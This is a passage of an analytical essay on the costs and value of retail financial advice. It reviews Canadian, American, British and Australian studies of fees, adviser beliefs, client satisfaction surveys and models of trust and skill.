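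Even with half a million clients, these estimates are not very precise. The statistics in the draft imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for the −3.07% estimate, so the true shortfall could plausibly be between 1.3 and 4.8 points. More clients would hardly narrow that range, because they all invested in much the same markets during the same 14 years. The fees are much more certain because they don't depend on a model of risk.

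The benchmark also has no fees, unlike any fund a client could actually buy. The published comparison with life-cycle funds implies that those funds cost about 1% a year in Canada, so a client who switched to one could expect to save about 1.5 points in fees. That is a better estimate of what she could have gained than the full three points.

Only part of the clients' shortfall went to their advisers. The researchers calculated what an adviser would have earned by holding an exact copy of the clients' portfolios and collecting the commission on them, and the alpha was still −2.26%. Advisers therefore received roughly one of the three percentage points, and their firms kept a little more. Clients who were happy to pay for planning and reassurance were also paying for expensive funds, and would have trailed the benchmark even if the advice had been free.

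Choosing a better adviser would have helped somewhat. When the researchers ranked advisers by the performance of the advisers' own investments, clients of the top tenth earned about 1.6 points a year more than clients of the bottom tenth. But it is hard to find advisers who beat the benchmark after costs. *The Costs and Benefits of Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), an earlier conference draft on similar data, compared the spread of results across advisers with what luck alone would produce and found no evidence of skill after fees, even among the best performers.

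The two firms in the later study handled only about 5% of the assets in their part of the industry, but their clients' funds cost about the same as the average Canadian fund. Canadian funds were expensive, and the data end in 2013, so the three points are not an estimate for other countries or for today.

### Advisers who buy what they recommend

Unusually, these data include the advisers' own investments. Of 4,407 advisers, 3,276 had a personal portfolio at their firm, and most of the others were just starting out. Clients could not see these portfolios unless the adviser chose to show them. If advisers know the funds they recommend are poor and sell them only for the commission, they should be buying something better for themselves.

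They were not. The 2018 draft gives these averages:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual charge of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Percentage of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Last year's performance of funds bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Annual turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Alpha after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The published charges differ by a hundredth of a percentage point. Advisers bought slightly more expensive funds than their clients did, traded more, and favoured the previous year's best-performing funds slightly more. They also collected commission on their own purchases, which made the expensive funds cheaper for them than for anyone else. Without the commission, their alpha would have been −3.66%, worse than their clients'.

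Advisers and their clients also often bought the same funds at about the same time. When an adviser bought a new fund, there was a 45% chance that at least one of the adviser's clients bought it in the same month. When the researchers matched advisers at random with other advisers' clients, the chance was never above 4%.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found evidence that advisers did not buy these funds just to tell clients they owned them too. They observed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, nearly 90% of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. After they no longer had clients, these people still bought actively managed funds that had recently done well, and the funds were just as expensive for their type. Habit or neglect does not explain this, because they traded even more than before. Their employers do not seem to have taught them to invest this way either, since advisers who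 had been clients first had already invested similarly.

Buying bad funds just to persuade clients would also cost an adviser more the larger the adviser's own portfolio was. Yet the advisers with the most money of their own at stake, relative to their clients' assets, invested more like their clients than other advisers did. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 points a year more if they had simply copied their clients' portfolios, and an adviser who buys a bad fund to persuade clients has no reason to buy an even worse one that the clients never see.

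So most of these advisers probably believed what they told their clients. A client might sensibly ask what an adviser owns, and many of these advisers could have truthfully answered that they owned the same funds. That answer would have made the client more confident in a portfolio that was likely to trail the market by about three percentage points a year.

Clients didn't seem to drive the mistaken advisers out of business, either. The advisers were independent franchisees with no salary, and the firms screened them only for the required licence, so an adviser survived by attracting and keeping clients. Those who bought expensive and poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues. This suggests that their costly investing habits did little to deter clients, though the number of clients doesn't measure satisfaction.

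*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the research, found a pattern that is hard to explain except by conflicts of interest. Many Canadian funds charged clients a penalty for selling in the first several years. When the penalty expired, the adviser could move the client to another fund and earn a new commission, or a higher continuing one. Advisers responded by switching clients, almost always into a fund of the same style. The switch did not improve the client's mix of investments, so its main effect was to pay the adviser.

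The same draft tries to measure whether advisers' pay or their beliefs matter more. Differences in pay explained 0.4% of the variation in how much clients chased past returns. Adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2%. This is good evidence that beliefs explain why one adviser's clients invest differently from another's, but weaker evidence about why advice was so expensive overall. Nearly all of these advisers worked under the same commission system, so comparing them cannot show that system's effect. Commission might, for example, attract people who already believe in expensive funds and let them earn a good living.

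Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that banning commissions may lower the cost of advice by less than regulators hope, because advisers with mistaken beliefs would keep recommending the same strategies. The industry may prefer this explanation to the usual one, that advisers are greedy, and five financial institutions provided data and C$55,000 in research support. But the researchers also reported that the industry's clients and advisers both trail the market by three percentage points a year, a result unlikely to please sponsors.

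### Funds that American brokers sell

The main American studies look at funds rather than individual clients. Some American funds sell through brokers and pay for the advice out of their fees, while others sell directly to people who choose for themselves. *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Brokers in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano, 2009) compared the two kinds between 1996 and 2004. The broker-sold funds generally had lower risk-adjusted returns, even before subtracting distribution costs, which include the broker's pay.

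The size of the gap depends on the type of fund and on how one averages. Reuter (2015), in *Revisiting the Performance of Broker-Sold Mutual Funds*, sets out the earlier results, in percentage points a year:

| Broker-sold minus direct-sold | Every fund counts equally | Larger funds count for more |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| Foreign shares | −2.08 | +1.83 |
| Bonds | −0.45 | −0.90 |
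| Money market | −0.08 | +0.04 |

The right-hand column is closer to what the average dollar of clients' money earned. By that measure, broker-sold funds did worse in American shares and in bonds, but considerably better in foreign shares. The claim that brokers sell worse funds is therefore fairly well supported for the largest ordinary categories, but wrong for at least one other.

Del Guercio and Reuter (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance and the Incentive to Generate Alpha*, suggest that broker-sold funds do worse even before the broker is paid because fund companies compete on whatever attracts money. In data from 1992 to 2004, people who invested directly moved their money towards funds with high alpha. Money in broker-sold funds followed raw returns and had no significant relationship with alpha. A fund can raise its raw return over time by taking more market risk, and the broker-sold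 funds did take more. Companies that sell through brokers therefore have less reason to pay for talented managers. Companies that sold directly tended to hire managers from universities whose students had higher maths scores.

Among broker-sold funds, actively managed funds trailed index funds by 1.12 to 1.32 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk, yet index funds held less than 2% of the money. Among direct-sold funds, the two types did not differ meaningfully. These results are more favourable to active management than the Canadian ones, and they suggest that the underperformance has more to do with how funds are sold than with how managers pick shares.

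The gap later shrank. In 2015, when the Department of Labor was considering stricter rules for advice on retirement accounts, the government estimated the cost of conflicted advice at 1% a year. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, objected that newer data showed smaller differences. Reuter examined data from 2003 to 2012 and found the objection partly right. Broker-sold active funds in American shares trailed broker-sold index funds by 0.64 percentage points a year. They trailed direct-sold active funds by 0.65 to 0.70 points when funds were weighted by size, and by about 0.30 points when they were weighted equally.

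Distribution fees explained part of the remaining gap, and adding them back cut the larger estimate to about 0.4 points. Adding them back makes sense if they are a fair price for advice, but not if brokers steer clients to funds because those funds pay higher fees. Reuter thinks the true shortfall for American shares probably lies between 0.37 and 0.70 points. His database classified some funds differently from the one used in earlier studies, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was real. Even so, the older figure of about one point is no longer a sound estimate of the current shortfall.

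### What clients would have earned without an adviser

Whether advice harmed a client depends on what she would have done without it, as Reuter and Schoar argue. She might have left everything in cash, put it all into her employer's shares, or sold in the first bad month.

Comparing advised and unadvised people doesn't settle this, because people who seek advice differ from those who don't. Chalmers and Reuter, whose research includes *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (2020), studied an American university pension plan in which members could choose to invest through a broker. According to Del Guercio and Reuter's summary, those who did were younger, less educated and lower paid than the members who invested for themselves. Of those using a broker, 25% felt comfortable changing their investments without consulting the broker, compared with 44% of the others, and 70%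 considered face-to-face meetings important, compared with 39%.

According to the 2014 conference draft by Foerster and colleagues, members who took advice earned less than both passive benchmarks and members who managed their own accounts. The comparison with other members is probably unfair to the brokers, since their clients might also have done worse than those members without advice. Chalmers and Reuter also found that advised members did worse than life-cycle funds, as Foerster and colleagues note in their published article. That comparison is more useful because holding a life-cycle fund takes no skill. An employer can offer one, and a nervous employee can choose it by her retirement date. But the comparison still assumes that she would otherwise have held the fund rather than cash.

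Linnainmaa and colleagues cite several other studies, including research by Hoechle, Ruenzi, Schaub and Schmid, in which broker-sold funds or advised accounts did worse than self-directed ones. The more such results there are, the less likely it is that one unusual bank or fund company explains them. But the selection problem remains if the studies all compare people who wanted help with people who did not.

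Clients in Canada who were forced to change advisers invested differently under the new one, which shows that advisers shape their clients' portfolios. But these clients had an adviser both before and after the change, so their records cannot show how they would have invested without one.

To estimate the effect of having an adviser, Foerster and colleagues used a change in the law, described in their conference draft. In 2001 most of Canada, but not Quebec, began to require fund dealers and their advisers to register, which reduced the supply of advisers. The researchers used a household survey to compare families in the affected provinces with families in Quebec, before and after the rule. Families in the affected provinces became less likely to use an adviser, for a reason that had little to do with their own abilities or wishes. From this the researchers estimated that having an adviser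 leads households to hold more risky assets and to trade more.

That fits the model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, in which advisers get nervous clients to hold shares and the clients keep part of the extra return. However, in the 2014 working-paper version of *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that fees used up all of this gain for the average client. They estimated fees at more than 2.7% a year, and later lowered the figure to 2.5%. The published article's abstract no longer mentions the gain from extra risk, so this result is best treated as tentative.

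The arithmetic shows why the gain is so easy to lose. Suppose that shares are expected to earn 5 points a year more than cash. If an adviser raises the percentage of a client's money in shares by D, her expected return before fees rises by 5 × D. If advice adds c points a year to her costs, she breaks even when

D = c / 5.

For someone who would otherwise hold cash at no charge, c is about 2.5, so the adviser must persuade her to put half her money into shares before she can expect to gain anything. If the adviser gets her to 60%, she can expect to earn half a percentage point a year more than cash. Assuming that the share market's volatility is 15%, her savings will fluctuate by about 9% a year. Her Sharpe ratio is about 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the market. Hardly anyone who saw these figures would accept that much risk for such a small expected gain.

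For someone who would otherwise have bought a life-cycle fund, c is about 1.5. The adviser would have to raise her holding of shares by 30 percentage points just to make up for the cost, and she could have taken the extra risk more cheaply on her own. The same advice may therefore help the first client a little and cost the second a lot. We can't tell from averages in account records how many clients of each kind there are. These averages also leave out any benefit from saving more, because they measure what each invested dollar earned.

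Most of this uncertainty goes away if the comparison is with the same client keeping the same adviser but holding cheaper funds. It requires no guess about how she would behave alone, and she would keep the meetings, the plan and the encouragement to stay invested. The American data on broker-sold index funds come close to this comparison, because brokers could already sell those funds but rarely did. In Canada, more than half of the 100 largest fund families offered a passive option. Canadian funds also came in a version that paid no commission, and with that version the fund company could arrange a separate fee from the client's account to the adviser. If an index fund charged 0.5% and the adviser charged 1%, the total would be 1.5%, one percentage point less than these clients were paying.

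Advisers might still have turned away some clients with small accounts under such an arrangement, since an adviser who earned 5% on the sale of a fund may have accepted clients whom an adviser earning 1% a year would not. Those clients would then have invested alone, and the answer would again depend on what they would have done with their money.

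## What clients say in surveys and reviews

One of the best sources on what clients think of their advisers is Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It regularly surveys a random sample of households, which makes its figures more reliable than those of firms that survey their own clients. For the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 1,024 adults who had received professional advice on investments or pensions in the previous 12 months rated their adviser from 0 to 10. Of these, 45% gave a 9 or 10, 36% gave a 7 or 8, and 16% gave 6 or less. The table shows the percentage who gave a 9 or 10 to each question the FCA asked about the adviser and the advice:

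| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the adviser | 47% | 54% | 48% | 45% |
| Trust in the adviser | 55% | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Confidence in the advice | – | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| Clarity of the advice | – | 59% | 57% | 52% |

Most clients are satisfied, though fewer are delighted than in 2020. The FCA does not explain the decline. The percentage who met their adviser in person fell from 89% in 2020 to 54% in 2022, which may have made the service feel less personal, but satisfaction had not recovered by 2024, when the percentage was back up to 61%.

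Most clients also accepted the price. Of those who paid a fee, 68% thought it was "good value/about right" and 18% thought it was too expensive. The survey offered "good value" and "about right" as a single answer, so the results don't distinguish clients who were pleased with the fee from those who merely put up with it. For 85% of those who paid a fee, it came out of their investments, where it is easy to overlook. Few had another price to compare it with, since only 35% of those who had found their adviser in the past few years had looked at more than one adviser.

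The FCA also questioned 274 people who had at least £100,000 and used a wealth manager, a firm that buys and sells investments for its clients without asking them each time. It asked whether their portfolio's performance justified the fees, especially compared with alternatives such as index funds. Half said yes, 10% said no, and 41% were unsure or had not compared. Yet 79% gave their wealth manager a 7 or more, so at least 29% were fairly or very satisfied without believing that performance justified the fees. Some of them may value the service for other reasons, but those who have not compared it with alternatives cannot know how much those other benefits cost them.

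### What clients base their ratings on

ASIC, the Australian regulator behind the shadow shopping studies, commissioned a survey of 2,545 people, along with group discussions and interviews, for *Financial advice: What consumers really think* (2019). Many participants felt unable to judge an adviser's expertise, so they relied on what they could observe, especially the adviser's manner. They looked for someone who listened, avoided jargon and did not seem pushy. Some took an expensive car, or a mention of children at private school, as a sign of competence, though an adviser might be able to afford both by selling high-commission products.

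In the survey, 43% of people who had recently received advice said it was important that an adviser took the time to understand them and their goals, and just as many wanted someone they felt comfortable talking to. Only 13% said low cost was important, compared with 30% of all Australians, so an adviser has little to gain from charging low fees, at least with existing clients. The difference does not show that advice makes clients careless about fees, because people who care about cost may be less likely to hire an adviser.

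Craig (2017), who interviewed British consumers for the FCA, found much the same. The 14 advised clients in her study were highly satisfied, and they most valued the peace of mind that they were doing the right thing for their financial goals. That is a real benefit, but clients can get it from bad advice too. They had usually accepted a recommended adviser with little checking, relying on intuition and rapport. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they help explain the survey figures.

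Online reviews show a similar pattern, though they are a less reliable source. InvestmentNews' *Investment performance takes a back seat to the human touch* (2025) reports Wealthtender's analysis of 2,568 American reviews. Wealthtender publishes reviews of advisers and benefits when advisers use them for marketing. It classed 86% of the reviews as strongly positive. Only one in ten focused on investments, while 38% mentioned personalised planning. Reviewers were nearly 25 times more likely to name their adviser than only the firm.

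The 86% is close to useless as an estimate of client satisfaction. Advisers can choose which clients to ask for a review, and a client who is pleased with her adviser is more likely to agree to write one. The topics of the reviews are more informative, because they show what happy clients praise. Clients may still care about returns but say little about them because they assume their returns are fine or have no idea whether they are.

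### Who answers the questions

In the ASIC survey, 36% of people who had recently received advice had "a great deal" of trust in financial advisers, compared with 14% of all Australians. Advisers may have earned this trust, but trusting people may also be more likely to seek advice, and people who lost trust in advisers may have stopped using them.

Burke and Hung (2015), in *Trust and Financial Advice*, provide evidence that trusting people are more likely to seek advice. Members of an American panel rated their trust in banks, insurers, brokers, investment advisers and the stock market. Among those who had not retired, 53% of people with above-average trust consulted a planner or broker about retirement saving, compared with 34% of people with below-average trust. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and financial knowledge.

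Burke and Hung also examined an experiment in which panel members divided imaginary savings among six funds. Some could choose to see advice first, and the more trusting people were more likely to do so. The advice was a few simple rules, such as not to put more than 95% in shares, and reading these is very unlikely to have made anyone trust the financial industry. However, they measured trust two years after the experiment. A good adviser earlier in life might also have made some people both more trusting and keener on advice, and Burke and Hung accept that they cannot rule this out.

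Among panel members who had an adviser, those who distrusted the financial industry were less satisfied with the service and less likely to believe that the adviser acted in their interest. This suggests that a rating partly measures the client's attitude to finance in general, which the adviser only partly shapes. But the satisfaction ratings date from 2007 and the trust scores from 2011, so a bad adviser could have caused the distrust.

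Surveys of current clients also miss people who were so unhappy that they left. The FCA survey includes those who switched to another adviser within the year but not those who gave up on advice earlier. Suppose that for every 100 clients in the survey, 16 of them dissatisfied, another nine had left in the previous year, which is about the rate in the Canadian records. If all nine had been dissatisfied, the dissatisfied share would be 25 out of 109, or roughly 23%. One year's departures therefore would not change the finding that most clients are satisfied, though departures over many years might have a larger effect. Many dissatisfied clients also remain in the sample, since only 20% of those who gave their adviser a low score said they were very unlikely to use the same one again.

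Complaints are an incomplete measure of poor advice. In the past year, 1.6% of British investors told the FCA that they had received poor advice from an adviser. The percentage among clients must be higher, because this figure includes investors who had no adviser. However, people can only report poor advice that they recognise. Of investors who had a problem with an investment, an online platform or advice, only 17% complained. Nearly half of those who did not complain thought there was no point.

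### Whether ratings follow returns

Clients do care about performance. J.D. Power's *Beyond Portfolio Management* (2013), in which the market research company advises financial firms on how to satisfy investors, compares the returns that American clients reported with how satisfied they were with their investment performance:

| | Low returns | High returns |
|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction with performance | 14% | 26% |
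| Low satisfaction with performance | 35% | 26% |

About 60% of clients were in a group where satisfaction matched returns. This sounds like a strong connection, but many would match by chance. J.D. Power does not say where it drew the line between high and low. The totals imply that about 51% of clients had high returns and 40% had high satisfaction. If the two were unrelated, the percentage that matched would be

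0.51 × 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.60 ≈ 50%.

The actual figure is only ten points better than that. The correlation between the two classifications is about 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. About 50% of clients with high returns were satisfied with performance, compared with about 29% of those with low returns.

Sorting people into two groups discards information, so the underlying correlation was probably higher. If returns and satisfaction both followed bell curves, the correlation would be roughly a third, and returns would still account for only about a tenth of the variation in satisfaction. This rating concerns performance specifically, so it should respond to returns more than any other rating. Ratings of the adviser as a whole cover much else, so they probably follow returns less closely.

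Clients reported their own returns in this comparison, which could bias the result in either direction. Random memory errors would make the relationship between returns and ratings look weaker than it is. But a client who likes her adviser may remember a better return than she had, which would make the relationship look stronger.

J.D. Power found that clients who were happier with performance than their returns would predict were more likely to have a written financial plan. Only 3% of these clients said their adviser contacted them too little, compared with 9% of clients who were less happy than their returns would predict. J.D. Power recommends that firms use plans, collaboration and clear communication to improve how clients perceive performance. A written plan can be valuable to clients. But if these steps work as J.D. Power suggests, a firm can raise its score for investment performance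 without improving clients' investments.

When clients' ratings do follow returns, they may reflect the market's performance rather than the adviser's. InvestorDaily's *Performance drives planner satisfaction* (2010) describes an Australian survey of 418 investors by the University of Adelaide for the financial company Lifeplan. Satisfaction with investment performance fell by 13.8% between April and October 2010, which Lifeplan attributed to the share market. Lifeplan's head complained that some clients expect advisers to predict the market and blame them when it falls. He had an interest in defending advisers, but he was right that they can't control the market. But overall satisfaction fell by only 2.6%, and trust and reliability rose by 5%, so clients seem to have blamed their advisers less than the article's title implies.

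Suppose, as in the earlier example, the market's return has a standard deviation of 15% a year and the adviser's choices add an independent difference with a standard deviation of 5%. Variances add, so the variance of the client's return is 15² + 5² = 250, of which the market contributes 225, or 90%. Even if a client's rating perfectly followed her returns from year to year, it would mostly track the market. Luck would also account for much of the remaining 10%. Clients could remove the market's effect by comparing their returns with a benchmark, but the American fund data suggest that brokers' clients rarely do.

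Craig warns of the same problem in her interviews. British clients were earning mostly good returns in 2016, and she notes that this may have improved their opinion of the advice.

### Whether clients know what they earned

A client's rating can reflect returns only to the extent that the client roughly knows what they were. *Why Inexperienced Investors Do Not Learn* (Glaser and Weber, 2007) compared 215 online-broker customers' estimates of their past returns with their account records. According to LeCompte's summary in *Naive Investors*, the customers overestimated their returns between 1997 and 2000 by an average of 11.5 percentage points a year. The correlation between estimated and actual returns was −0.07, so customers who gave high estimates were no more likely to have earned high returns.

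These investors chose their own shares during an unusually turbulent period, so the error may be larger or smaller among advised clients in calmer markets. An adviser might send clearer reports than an online broker did in 2000. But advised clients may also follow their accounts less closely because they have hired someone else to manage them, and people who pick their own shares are presumably more interested than most in how well they did.

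A later study found a weak relationship instead of none. In July 2020, Gödker, Odean and Smeets surveyed 1,479 Dutch investors who managed their own accounts (*Disposed to Be Overconfident*, 2025). Each investor estimated what percentage of the bank's other investors had earned a higher return in 2019, and the researchers compared the estimate with the investor's true rank. On average, investors placed themselves at the 56th percentile and were actually at the 55th. Individual estimates were much less accurate. When one investor ranked 50 percentiles above another, her estimate of her own rank was, on average, only about eight percentiles higher than the other's.

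This shows that an average can be accurate even when individual errors are large, although it is not an exact replication because estimating a rank differs from estimating a return. A firm that surveyed these investors might conclude that they knew how well they had done, but their answers would be little help in identifying those who had done badly.

The investors seemed to judge themselves partly by how often they had sold a share at a profit. Those who had sold more shares at a gain than at a loss thought they ranked higher, even after the researchers adjusted for their true rank. Counting profitable sales is a poor way to measure performance because it ignores the shares investors still hold. Someone who sells her winners and keeps her losers will show gains on her sales even though the shares she still holds have lost money.

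To test whether the sales caused the confidence, Gödker and colleagues ran an experiment with 301 Americans, who picked shares in a simulated market. A computer sold mainly winning shares for some participants, chosen at random, and mainly losing shares for the others. Both groups earned about the same overall and could see their gains and losses on the shares they still held. Yet participants whose winners were sold put their chance of finishing in the top half of a future group at 59%, compared with 47% for the others. The experiment did not test how clients judge advisers, but if they judge them in the same way, an adviser could look more skilful by selling winners and keeping losers.

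Memory may add to the problem. When the Dutch investors were offered €10 for each correct answer, those who responded recalled selling an average of 4.22 shares at a gain in 2019, while the bank's records showed 2.17. They remembered their losses about correctly. But the records probably missed some gains, because the researchers could count a sale only if they also had data on the purchase, and their data began in 2013. Shares bought before then and sold in 2019 would often have made a profit. There is other evidence of selective memory, though. According to Bocconi University, a separate study, *Investor Memory*, found that people remember too many good investment results and too few bad ones.

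Researchers could test clients' ratings of their advisers the way they tested these investors' opinions of themselves, by matching each client's survey answers to her account. The satisfaction surveys from Britain, Australia and the United States did not do this, so they cannot show whether a client is satisfied because her investments have done well or because she wrongly believes they have.

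## Whether staying with an adviser shows the advice is worth its price

A client who doesn't know what her investments earned may still be getting good value from her adviser. She may have wanted a retirement plan or help to stop worrying about money, and she knows better than any researcher how much she used to worry. If she keeps paying for years, the simplest explanation is that she thinks the service is worth it. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose. It is the strongest defence of satisfied clients, provided that an adviser whose portfolios trail the market still offers something worth buying.

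### Trust as a way to take risk

*Money Doctors*, by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), models a trusted adviser who gets nervous clients to hold shares. It compares advisers and fund managers to doctors, because patients want a doctor they trust even for routine treatment that any doctor would provide in the same way. In the model, clients' trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising, and does not depend on past returns.

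A client puts a fraction x of her savings into shares:

x = (R − f) / (a × V),

where R is the return she expects from shares above that of cash, f is the manager's fee, V is the variance of the shares' return, and a is her anxiety about taking risk. Anxiety is lower with a manager she trusts, so she invests more. When she is alone it is infinite, and she holds only cash.

Suppose that R is 5 points a year, the volatility of shares is 15%, the client's anxiety with her favourite manager is 4, and he charges 1.25%. She puts 0.0375 / (4 × 0.0225), or about 42%, of her savings into shares. After the fee, she earns on average about 1.6 points a year more than she would in cash. Her anxiety about the risk offsets half of that gain, so she is as well off as if she had received an extra 0.8 points for certain. She would have earned more in an index fund, but she would have been too anxious to buy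 one.

The manager can charge a fee because the client would be more anxious with anyone else. With two managers competing for clients, Gennaioli and colleagues find that

f = θ / (1 + θ) × R / 2,

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unequally clients trust the two. If clients trust both equally, θ is 0 and competition drives the fee to zero. At the other extreme the fee is a quarter of R, which is the 1.25% in the example.

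Canadian clients paid much more than that. They held about 73% of their portfolios in risky assets, so if those assets earn 5 points more than cash, a typical portfolio would earn about 3.7 points more. Costs of 2.5% took about two-thirds of that extra return. In the model, even a manager whose clients would never leave would take only half of it, since f × (R − f) is largest when f is half of R. The model leaves out the cost of running a fund, so real fees should be somewhat higher than it predicts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that clients were paying for more than relief from anxiety, or did not notice what they were paying.

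Gennaioli and colleagues count the client's comfort as a real benefit. They accept that clients may trust a manager partly because they overrate the manager's expertise, but argue that such clients may still be better off for having invested in shares. They don't analyse that case fully. Two of them, Shleifer and Vishny, had co-founded an investment firm, and they disclose that Vishny still owned part of it.

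### Why a trusted manager follows fashion

The same model predicts that managers will cater to clients who want whatever has recently done well. The return clients expect determines both how much they invest and how high a fee they accept, so a manager's profit from a fund is proportional to the square of that expected return.

Suppose two funds are equally risky, and clients expect a fashionable one to beat cash by 8 percentage points and a dull one by 4. The manager's profit is proportional to 8² + 4² = 80. If clients expected 6 points from each, it would be proportional to 6² + 6² = 72. A manager who persuaded clients to lower their expectations for the fashionable fund and raise them for the dull one, so that they expected 6 points from each, would lose a tenth of his profit, even if the fashionable fund was the worse of the two.

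Over time, a manager who resists fashion should earn better returns and attract new clients. Gennaioli and colleagues show that if clients trust all managers equally, the managers cannot all follow fashion, because one of them could gain by choosing the better investment. But if clients are completely attached to their managers, all the managers may follow fashion if they care enough about this year's fees, or if returns depend so much on luck that skill is hard to see. So the attachment that makes a nervous client willing to invest also weakens her manager's reason to invest her money well.

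### Who invests because of an adviser

Some evidence supports the idea that trust makes people willing to take risk. In a laboratory experiment by Weber, Germann and Loos, reported in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, participants first played a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. They then took substantially more risk with managers who had returned more money, even when those managers charged more. Returning money suggests honesty but not investment skill. However, Inderst and Georgarakos, in *Financial Advice and Stock Market Participation*, found that trust in advice affected whether households held risky assets only if they rated their own financial ability as low. The model therefore seems to describe clients who doubt their financial ability much better than it describes others.

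Better evidence on what people do without an adviser comes from a Canadian rule that required fund dealers to register. *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of more than 30,000 households between 1999 and 2004 to compare the five provinces that adopted the rule in 2001 with the five that did not. Earlier drafts compared Quebec with the rest of the country.

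The rule reduced the chance that a household used an adviser by 3 percentage points, from 35%. It had no noticeable effect on the use of advisers at banks, which it did not cover, so a general change in the affected provinces probably doesn't explain the drop. The chance of owning a mutual fund fell by 2.3 points, mostly among households with little wealth, which held more cash instead. The average percentage of savings in shares fell by 1.7 points. If this happened only because fewer people had advisers, losing an adviser reduced the percentage of a household's savings in shares by roughly 1.7 / 3, or 57 points. The researchers estimate this effect at 52 points. They also estimate that having an adviser raises the chance of owning any shares by 44 points.

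These effects are large enough to make advice worthwhile for some people. If shares again earn 5 points more than cash, holding an extra 52% of savings in shares adds 2.6 points a year before costs. New clients of two large dealers held about 77% of their accounts in shares, so a household would have to give an adviser about two-thirds of its savings to reach 52%. At 2.5% a year, that would cost about 1.7% of all its savings, leaving a gain of about 0.9 points a year while exposing the household to a volatility of nearly 8%. This rough estimate is more favourable than the earlier working paper's conclusion that fees used up the whole gain. The gain would disappear if shares earned only about 3.3 points more than cash.

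The estimate also applies to a particular group, because the fall in adviser use came from households that would otherwise have signed up. Households that already had an adviser used one at about the same rate after the rule as before. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a first adviser can get a cautious household to invest, but it doesn't show what a client gains by staying for another ten years, since by then she might be willing to hold a cheap fund by herself.

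*Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, reported that clients became more willing to take risk the longer they had been with an adviser. But it used the length of the relationship as a measure of trust, and people can also stay out of habit.

### What Canadian clients paid for

Previtero and Xing widen the defence from reassurance to everything else an adviser does. In their model, a client invests if

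alpha before fees + value of other services − fee > 0,

with each term a percentage of her money. Suppose that a fund matches the market before fees and charges 2%. A client who thinks the planning and tax help are worth 2.5% will invest, and one who thinks they are worth 1.5% will not. The fund can trail its benchmark every year and still keep the first client. In fact, if an adviser has some freedom to set the price, the model predicts that better services will go with worse returns after fees, because the adviser can charge more for them. Poor net returns are therefore no evidence against the services.

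Previtero and Xing tested the model on their Canadian records, which cover more than 3,000 advisers. They examined what determined the total fees an adviser's clients paid, which averaged about C$170,000 a year. Neither the clients' risk-adjusted returns nor the adviser's own investment record made a clear difference. Total fees were about C$1,500 higher for each additional client and about C$31,000 higher for each additional plan per client. Previtero and Xing conclude that planning and similar services are the main source of advisers' revenue.

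A "plan" here is a type of account, such as one for retirement or a child's education. An adviser may do real planning before opening one, and regulators require an annual client survey for each account, which takes time. But an adviser could also open an education account without working out how much the family needs to save. The number of accounts is at best an indirect measure of how much planning clients receive, and it does not measure the quality of that planning.

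The link between clients and revenue also exists partly because advisers with more clients usually manage more money, and nearly all fees were a percentage of the money invested. When Previtero and Xing measured fees as a percentage of that money instead, advisers whose clients had more plans did not charge more. All their variables together explained less than 3% of the variation in advisers' dollar revenue.

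Performance may have made no difference because clients cared about other things, or because they could not tell how their investments had done, as the evidence on investors' memories suggests. Revenue would look the same in either case.

Previtero and Xing's estimate of what the services are worth has the same problem, because an overcharge that clients had not noticed would produce the same result. They find that each client adds only about C$18 a year to a fund's fees, regardless of how much she invests. A typical client held 4.7 funds, which brings the total to about C$84. They consider this a low estimate of the cost of serving her, and in their model the true cost could be twice as much. But the average account of C$55,300 paid about C$1,350 a year. Using the model, they attribute most of the rest to the value that clients place on the services, which comes to between 2.3% and 2.8%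 of the clients' money.

Previtero and Xing say they do not address whether the price is fair, and they leave to future research whether planning is worth an extra C$235 a year to a client with the median account. Their study therefore offers a reason clients might willingly pay for advice that lowers their returns, but does not show that the advice is worth its price.

### Skilled advisers and charlatans

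Previtero and Xing base their main argument that the services are valuable on how long clients stay. They add two kinds of adviser to the model, skilled advisers whose services are worth something and charlatans whose services are worth nothing. A new client can't tell them apart. Each year she updates her opinion based on her impression of the service, then decides whether to stay and how much to invest. Skilled advisers should therefore keep their clients longer and receive more of their money to invest over time.

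Learning is slow even in the model. In the researchers' numerical example, 40% of advisers are skilled, and their services are worth 5% of the client's money a year. The client's impression in any one year has a standard deviation of 10 points. If her impressions average exactly 5% over t years, the odds that her adviser is skilled are

(0.4 / 0.6) × e^(t/8).

After four years she can be 52% sure that he is skilled, and after ten years 70%.

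The records fit several of the model's predictions. The exit rate is low, at 8.8% a year, although the average stay falls from 11.4 years to 6.7 if one also counts clients whose adviser left the business. The fifth of advisers who managed the most money had 71% of the total and lost 7.9% of their clients a year, compared with 9.5% for the fifth who managed the least. Clients also kept adding money, on average almost C$4,000 in the year after joining and about C$900 in the tenth year. The average number of plans per client rose from 1.8 to 2.3. Previtero and Xing conclude that clients gradually recognise skilled advisers and drive charlatans out of business.

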